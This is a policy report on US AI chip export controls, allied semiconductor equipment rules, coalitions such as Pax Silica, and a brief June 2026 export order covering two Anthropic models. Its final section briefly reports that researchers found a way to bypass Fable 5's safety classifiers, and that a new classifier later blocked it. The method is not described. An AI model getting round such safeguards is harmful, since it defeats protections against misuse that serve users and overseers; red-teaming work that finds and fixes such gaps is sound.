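| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies | Largely unrestricted |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland | By licence, with a limit for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The standard limit for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Smaller purchases did not count towards the limit, but according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, exporters had to notify the government before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more.

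SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, predicted in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the rule would change where companies built data centres more than how many chips they bought. Projects in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East might suffer, but construction in Tier 1 countries and by large American cloud companies abroad would make up much of the difference. This would have made diversion easier to police, since fewer and better-known companies would hold the chips. The expected shift also helps explain why partner governments objected to a system that favoured American companies on their territory.

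In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, during which the old text remained in the regulations and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

### Selling to China by licence

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a specified export now needs a licence. Nvidia had to stop selling the H20 to China immediately and took a $4.5 billion charge, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*.

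Nine months later the government began to consider licences for selling China much better chips than the H20. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence for any advanced AI chip going there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP. The chips also had to have a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes data, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials were now measuring memory bandwidth, which had been the H20's strength. The bureau gave Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is almost seven times the H20's, and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualified. Exporters had to check their customers and could sell China at most half as much of a product as they sold in the United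 States.

Chinese companies could also use chips that stayed abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, restated that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore has needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory over a network, which is called remote access.

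### The rule of 19 November 2026

The government responded with a 132-page rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau issued it at their direction. The most detailed account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

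The main provision is an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

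The provision still applies to chips after the first sale. For example, a data centre in Norway might buy chips to serve European customers and rent them to a Chinese laboratory two years later. That change of use needs a licence if the rental exceeds the threshold, even if the data centre has been sold in the meantime. US rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but this provision has no such exemption, so it covers a server assembled abroad if the server contains the chips.

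Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, they must stop serving those companies or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot take back chips already exported, so it threatens to restrict the owner's future purchases. This should work on a growing cloud company, but a company that does not expect to buy more American chips has less reason to comply.

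The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Commerce warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements. These provisions resemble the second tier of the Diffusion Rule but cover far fewer countries and set no national limits.

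The new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control category for model weights. It kept the provision that applies US controls worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It also tightened the checks that chip factories must make before accepting a customer's design. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip, and there are now fewer ways to show that it is not.

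The effects were quick, though the only figures come from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's research, reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. By early December the firm had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. Delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence, so this total does not yet measure what Chinese companies have lost.

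### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre can rent about 760 of them (12,000,000 / 15,800) to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. The limit is lower for newer chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. The limit is therefore 222 chips, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

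This is very little by the standards of the leading laboratories. CSIS estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips. If they were A100s, the best available at the time, they came to about 125 million TPP, ten times the limit. But 760 H100s are still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 hours, which 760 H100s running continuously could supply in about five months.

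To stop operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company in Johor has two sites, each with 400 H100s rented to Chinese customers. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, but if the sites are linked, their total of 12.6 million exceeds it and the company's suppliers need a licence.

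Counting the whole site closes the main gap in the Cold War limits, which applied to each computer separately, but leaves a similar gap between sites. A Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies, 3,500 in all, without reaching the limit at any of them. It would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for its customers would be easier. The Bureau might argue that the laboratory's software had linked the sites by dividing the work among them. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be major subjects of the public comments due by 19 January 2027. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and keep running models abroad.

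### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts them by comparing speeds on 8-bit numbers. Others use TPP, which can give quite different results. A B300 equals 3.4 H100s by TPP, but another common estimate is 2.5. None of these measures reflects memory or software, which tend to favour Nvidia.

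The best evidence on Chinese production concerns Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the memory available for each of Huawei's chips, because memory limited production. It concluded that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the TPP of an H100, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch's error ranges, the share reached 6 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had forecast 4 per cent for 2026, using a different and deliberately generous assumption about Huawei's production, and a fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

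In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. From these they estimated how much power the buildings could use and, with figures on Huawei's sales, which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90 per cent range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

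The gap in total computing capacity between the two countries is smaller. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution publication, that the United States had roughly seven times China's capacity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates five times. By these estimates, China would have between an eighth and a sixth of the two countries' combined capacity. This share is larger than one would expect from Huawei's output because Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips, including those they bought legally before each time the rules were tightened.

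American laboratories have a much smaller lead in models. Wang puts it at six to nine months, and AI Futures Project at three to six months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says several months or more. Computing power clearly matters, but having five to seven times as much has not produced a lead of years.

### Diverted chips

Estimates of how many chips reached China despite the controls vary widely. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. Many more came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. It produced about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for a Chinese company acting for Huawei. RAND considers them equivalent to about a million H100s. This fits Epoch's figures, since Huawei's 910C uses two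 dies and has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100.

SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 and its share of a server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s. If this is right, smuggling and other diversion have given China about as much computing power as Huawei produces in a year. The estimate comes from a single firm, and it may differ from RAND's partly because the two are eighteen months apart. But it makes enforcement look at least as important as the exact threshold.

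### Buying time or speeding up substitution

The case for the controls is that China cannot make up the shortage soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030 in chip quality and total output. Its factories cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which the United States and its allies also control. Memory is an even tighter constraint for now. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which the best AI chips use, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch estimates that smuggling ten times as much usable memory as China produces would raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

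The controls' share of the overall gap is harder to estimate. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. At equal prices, that spending would have bought a quarter as much computing power. By this rough calculation, the controls widened the gap from 4 times to 6.4 times, and most of it comes from the difference in spending. Brookings likewise names limited capital alongside the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The calculation may understate the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips.

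Opponents argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry and give that industry a market. Jensen Huang made this case as chief executive of Nvidia, which had sales to lose. *Escape Velocity*, by the market research firm Futurum, likewise argues that denial can work only for a limited time, and that the longer it lasts, the more it speeds up what it was meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese companies had begun running strong models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon and training some models on Chinese chips. It adds that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency improvements that Chinese laboratories have published. India also turned to developing its own technology in the 1980s, when the United States refused it a Cray supercomputer.

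Hugging Face finds only that the controls coincided with faster Chinese production, and China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for customers at home. More American chips in China would therefore probably take few sales from Huawei this year, and would add directly to what Chinese laboratories can use. Over a longer period, there is a stronger argument that the controls help China replace foreign chips. Guaranteed customers help pay for the memory plants and factories that Huawei needs, and by 2030 it plans to stack layers of circuits to compensate for its older machines. The controls may therefore hold China back for several years but also help to produce a stronger competitor in the 2030s.

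Changing the policy back and forth weakens both arguments. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, contrasts two approaches, bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle course more likely. China could then obtain some advanced chips but could not count on the next delivery. A Chinese company with a licensed supply of H200s would still have reason to invest in Huawei's chips, because a single letter ended sales of the H20.

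## Bringing allied suppliers into chip controls

American companies design the best AI chips, but they depend on factories, machines and memory from other countries. China can build more chips if those countries sell it the equipment that the United States withholds. Soon after the first chip controls of October 2022, an American official told Reuters that they "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The remark appears in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 study that compares export control law in the United States and allied countries.

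### Who holds each step

A chip begins as a design for billions of switches. A factory builds the design on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines add material, etch some of it away, and clean and inspect the result. For an AI chip, a packaging plant then mounts the finished silicon beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

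| Step | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon for less advanced models | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

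ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer.

The need for allies varies by chipmaking step. Only the Netherlands supplies EUV machines, so the United States has to persuade only one government to restrict them. But American and Japanese companies compete to sell etching and deposition machines. If the United States alone restricts those, a Chinese factory can order from Tokyo Electron instead, and the main effect is that American companies lose sales.

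Less advanced lithography machines matter too, because a factory without EUV can print fine patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces chips for Huawei this way. ASML also makes the best DUV machines.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The Netherlands had withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, but the new American rules of October 2022 restricted more equipment than either Dutch or Japanese controls did. The United States reportedly reached a deal with both governments, and in March 2023 they announced controls of their own despite Chinese pressure. A year earlier, China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that closer alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences".

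Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The Dutch rules took effect in September and covered ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some deposition equipment. CSIS calls the two sets of controls a legitimate breakthrough, but they were weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, had described several of these gaps to the Senate in February 2023.

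| | United States | Netherlands and Japan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing and other help | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even with foreign equipment | No comparable rule |
| Older or unlisted equipment | Needs a licence if it is going to an advanced chip factory in China | No licence needed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Controlled | No specific control |
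| Particular Chinese companies | Named on a public list, the Entity List | No comparable list of chip companies |
| Applications to sell to China | Officials generally presume refusal | No presumption of refusal in Japan |

Suppose a Chinese factory making advanced chips wants an etching machine slightly too old to appear on any control list. An American manufacturer would need a licence because of what the factory makes, and would probably not get one. Under the 2023 rules, a Japanese manufacturer could sell a similar machine without a licence and send engineers to keep it running. It could also sell parts to a Chinese company learning to build such machines, and those sales might do more lasting damage to the controls.

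The months between announcement and enforcement also gave Chinese companies time to stock up. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase was probably ordinary growth, since the figures include machines for older chips, which the controls were not meant to cover. But a lithography machine lasts for many years, so even a few months' warning can weaken the controls long after they take effect.

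In September 2024 the Netherlands closed part of the gap by extending its licence requirement to two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States already controlled these models through its extraterritorial rules, so the change returned those licensing decisions to the Dutch government.

### What allied law allows

A lack of legal powers explains only part of the difference. CSIS finds that American allies can generally add chips and chipmaking equipment to their national control lists without waiting for Wassenaar. The EU cannot order its members to do so, but Article 9 of its export control regulation lets each of them act alone on public security grounds, as the Netherlands did. Japan relied on a foreign trade law from 1949.

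The allies have much less power over particular buyers and uses. EU countries have no list of restricted buyers and must use sanctions law to target a company. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, though Japan's list covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS wrote, no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI or chip companies. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list in June 2025.

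End-use controls in allied countries mostly apply to weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with a possible exception in EU law. American controls on services were once limited to weapons of mass destruction, but in 2022 the United States extended them by deciding that help with advanced chipmaking in China "could involve 'support'" for such weapons. Its allies do not read their own laws that way. South Korea and Taiwan restrict some help for Chinese chipmakers, but under separate laws that protect industrial technology.

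No ally has a real equivalent of the extraterritorial rules the United States uses to control foreign products made with its technology. This limited Japan's controls in 2019, when it began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. Companies could avoid Dutch or Japanese equipment controls in the same way if they can make the machines elsewhere.

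New laws would fix these weaknesses only if governments were willing to use them. The Netherlands and Japan already had the power to restrict chipmaking equipment before the United States asked. CSIS leaves open whether they delayed because American diplomacy was poor or because they lacked the political will. They had more to lose than CoCom's members did, because China is one of the largest buyers of this equipment, while CoCom's members traded little with the Warsaw Pact. Since 2020, China has passed at least five laws that strengthen its own economic weapons, including powers to control exports based on the buyer or the use and to apply controls outside its borders.

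### American rules for allied companies

The United States can also try to control allied companies directly. A December 2024 rule claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment containing any amount of American integrated circuits. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth, because it includes chips made on American machines. Since almost any modern machine contains chips, the rule could reach nearly all the chipmaking equipment an ally makes.

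The rule exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. It covered South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory, even when a Korean company shipped them from Korea. South Korea could hope for an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

This approach has a better chance of working than the pipeline sanctions of 1982, when European governments told their companies to ignore American orders. An ally that adopts its own controls keeps the right to decide on its companies' exports, while one that refuses leaves those decisions to the US government. But this is still a threat, and an ally that passes a law under threat may not have officials who are keen to enforce it. The exporting country's officials are best placed to catch a false end-user.

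Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Persuading them became harder in January 2026, when Washington began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A Dutch or Japanese minister could reasonably wonder why ASML or Tokyo Electron should give up sales so that American companies could supply the finished chips.

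### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a broader coalition, Pax Silica, around the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). At a summit in June the State Department announced more signatories, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands. The total was by then over 20 countries, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

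Pax Silica's projects are mostly about investment and trade. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It also proposed spending up to $50 million on a "Silicon Highway", which would use cryptography and AI to verify cargo, starting in Panama. That system might help customs officers find smuggled chips, but it would also affect whose goods get through quickly. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

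Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to a State Department press release reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the declaration as a message to China ahead of a US-China summit four days later.

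The declaration identifies sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as assets to protect. The technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

The signatories proposed five working groups, which would cover policies that encourage innovation, the adoption of AI across the economy, cooperation on supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. Only the last is mainly about protection, and two are about promoting AI.

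The signatories took on no new legal duties to restrict exports. The declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty-like obligations and leaves specific measures to later decisions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It calls for stronger enforcement of national policies, but each government still decides what its policies are.

Singapore's signature on the declaration looks surprising because the United States imposed new licence requirements on the country the same week. A photo caption in The National's report, Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists Singapore among the signatories, and the State Department's release confirms this. Washington announced the new chip rule the next day, 16 November, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

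Singapore's government replied that it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). By 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for Singapore's "continued trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). So although Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, signing had not secured that access in advance.

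### How it compares with a supplier group

Pax Silica has some of the right members for a supplier group but few of the working parts.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Common list | Detailed, published lists of items | Two broad categories, with no list of items |
| Shared denials | Members notify one another of refused dual-use exports | No system announced |
| Rule against undercutting | Members must consult the government that refused | No rule announced |
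| Admission | By consensus, considering factors such as membership of the NPT | By signing a declaration; a draft US letter would discourage joining China's framework |

The lack of a list matters most because the other rules depend on it. Japan cannot tell South Korea that it has refused an export of "sensitive technology" unless both know which machines the term covers. The working group on security could in principle write such a list, but the signatories would face the same arguments over thresholds that have slowed Wassenaar.

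Membership is also incomplete for chip controls, because neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed in San Francisco. Their companies ASML and TSMC handle the two steps in chip production that are hardest to replace. Their absence may not be political, since the State Department presented the meeting as a retreat for founders. Still, Dutch officials would have to take part in any common rule on lithography.

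ChinaTechNews's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the State Department drafted the letter for 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. The letter warns that countries that join China's competing framework would probably lose their place in the American coalition. This suggests an unusual test for members. A supplier group needs to know whether a member can stop a diverted shipment, and a promise to stay out of a Chinese initiative is poor evidence of that.

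### China's objection and one-sided dependence

China objects to such a coalition. In August, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI and that countries had the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). After the San Francisco meeting, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation.

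A longer Chinese version, Zhang (2026), *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, also cites Spain's Elcano Institute, which described the original Pax Silica declaration as a non-binding political signal. That description fits poorly with the complaint about a supply-chain blockade, because a non-binding declaration cannot impose one, although it may lead to national controls that do.

For countries inside the coalition, the worry is that they may come to depend on the United States more than it depends on them. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that Helberg himself told Congress the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". The November rule, for example, exempts companies with American headquarters, as Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) also reports, so a Singaporean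 cloud company has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city does not.

The United States replies that the dependence is mutual. Helberg says that no country can build secure supply chains and trusted AI alone, and the declaration promises "mutually beneficial access" to new technology and less reliance on single suppliers. This argument is convincing for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. American chip companies cannot soon replace their machines and memory, so these countries can refuse a request from Washington or ask for something in return. Singapore and the Gulf states mainly offer money, energy, ports and sites for data centres, which the United States could more easily find elsewhere.

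Such countries can still gain some leverage by staying open to working with China. According to a CSIS report that Zhang cites, many middle powers have done so, taking part in a range of AI initiatives without choosing a side. The State Department's draft letter would make them give up that leverage without promising them chips in exchange.

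## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves for the first time. Customers used the models on remote servers over the internet, so the government could cut off foreign users without stopping a shipment. The order lasted eighteen days and raised the still unresolved legal question of whether someone who uses a model from abroad is importing anything.

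### From launch to recall

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At the launch, Anthropic said they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and sent any that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 had no such screening for cybersecurity work, and only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it.

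At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

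Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government was reacting to a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the bypass.

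Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
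|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected defenders |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The government kept some influence after the order ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with officials on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and had promised officials earlier access to future models.

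### Whether a reply is an export

Suppose an engineer in Toronto uses Fable 5 to check a program. Her prompt goes to a server in the United States, where the model runs and sends back text. She never receives any part of the model, but the June letter treated access like hers as an export of the model.

US law counts more than shipments as exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian employee, the law treats that as an export to Canada. But a release has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that "potential access" was not enough. Whether access counts as an export therefore depends on what the foreigner receives, as the table shows for controlled items.

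| What a foreign national receives | Outside the United States | Inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Export | Probably a deemed export |
| Source code, which programmers write and read | Export | Deemed export |
| Object code, the version that a computer runs | Export | Not a deemed export |
| Use of a hosted model | Not an export, on the department's past view | Probably not a deemed export |
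| An answer containing controlled technical information | Arguably an export | Arguably a deemed export |

Model weights fit export law best, because whoever holds them has the working model. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) concludes that a control on weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, not to ordinary users. Such a control might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

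In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had consistently found that using hosted software over a network was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

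The department could argue that AI models are different because of distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with great effort, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is not exact, since someone distilling a model wants its abilities and does not need its original weights. Even so, because distillation takes so many questions, it could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use more easily than a ban on the engineer in Toronto.

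Another theory is that some of the models' answers could themselves be exports. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to make a controlled weapon part might qualify. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any such answers or items.

The legal grounds Lutnick cited were also narrower than the order. One was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, which is hard to apply to every Canadian and Japanese citizen. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Sanctions law might have suited a hosted service better, since the Treasury already bans providing some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which could cover a model's answers.

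Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the courts little time to settle the question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), avoided that question by controlling the chips, which are physical goods and plainly within export law.

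### The control category for weights

The United States briefly had a control on model weights in its regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the control list. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. About 50,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, would need two months to perform that many operations.

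The entry also applied outside the United States. In the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over weights that a foreign company produced on controlled American chips, and over versions it modified by further training. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if the storage site met security conditions. The bureau also warned cloud companies to ask foreign customers who trained such a model whether they planned to export it.

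Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, but the Trump administration abandoned it two days earlier. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports.

4E091 controlled copies of a model, not access to one, so enforcing it in June would not have stopped anyone from using Fable 5. It would have helped keep unpublished weights out of insecure data centres, and the control list now has no entry written for that purpose. 4E091 also had a public threshold, so a developer could work out in advance whether it needed a licence. The June letter set no threshold, and other companies could not tell which of their models might be next. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could identify the capabilities that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that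 no existing entry covers.

### The dispute over the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such evaluations.

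Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already questioned whether this was lawful. In their 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they pointed out that the law on emerging technology requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control. They asked whether Lutnick had followed that law, whether officials had judged rival models by the same standard, and what would persuade them to restore access.

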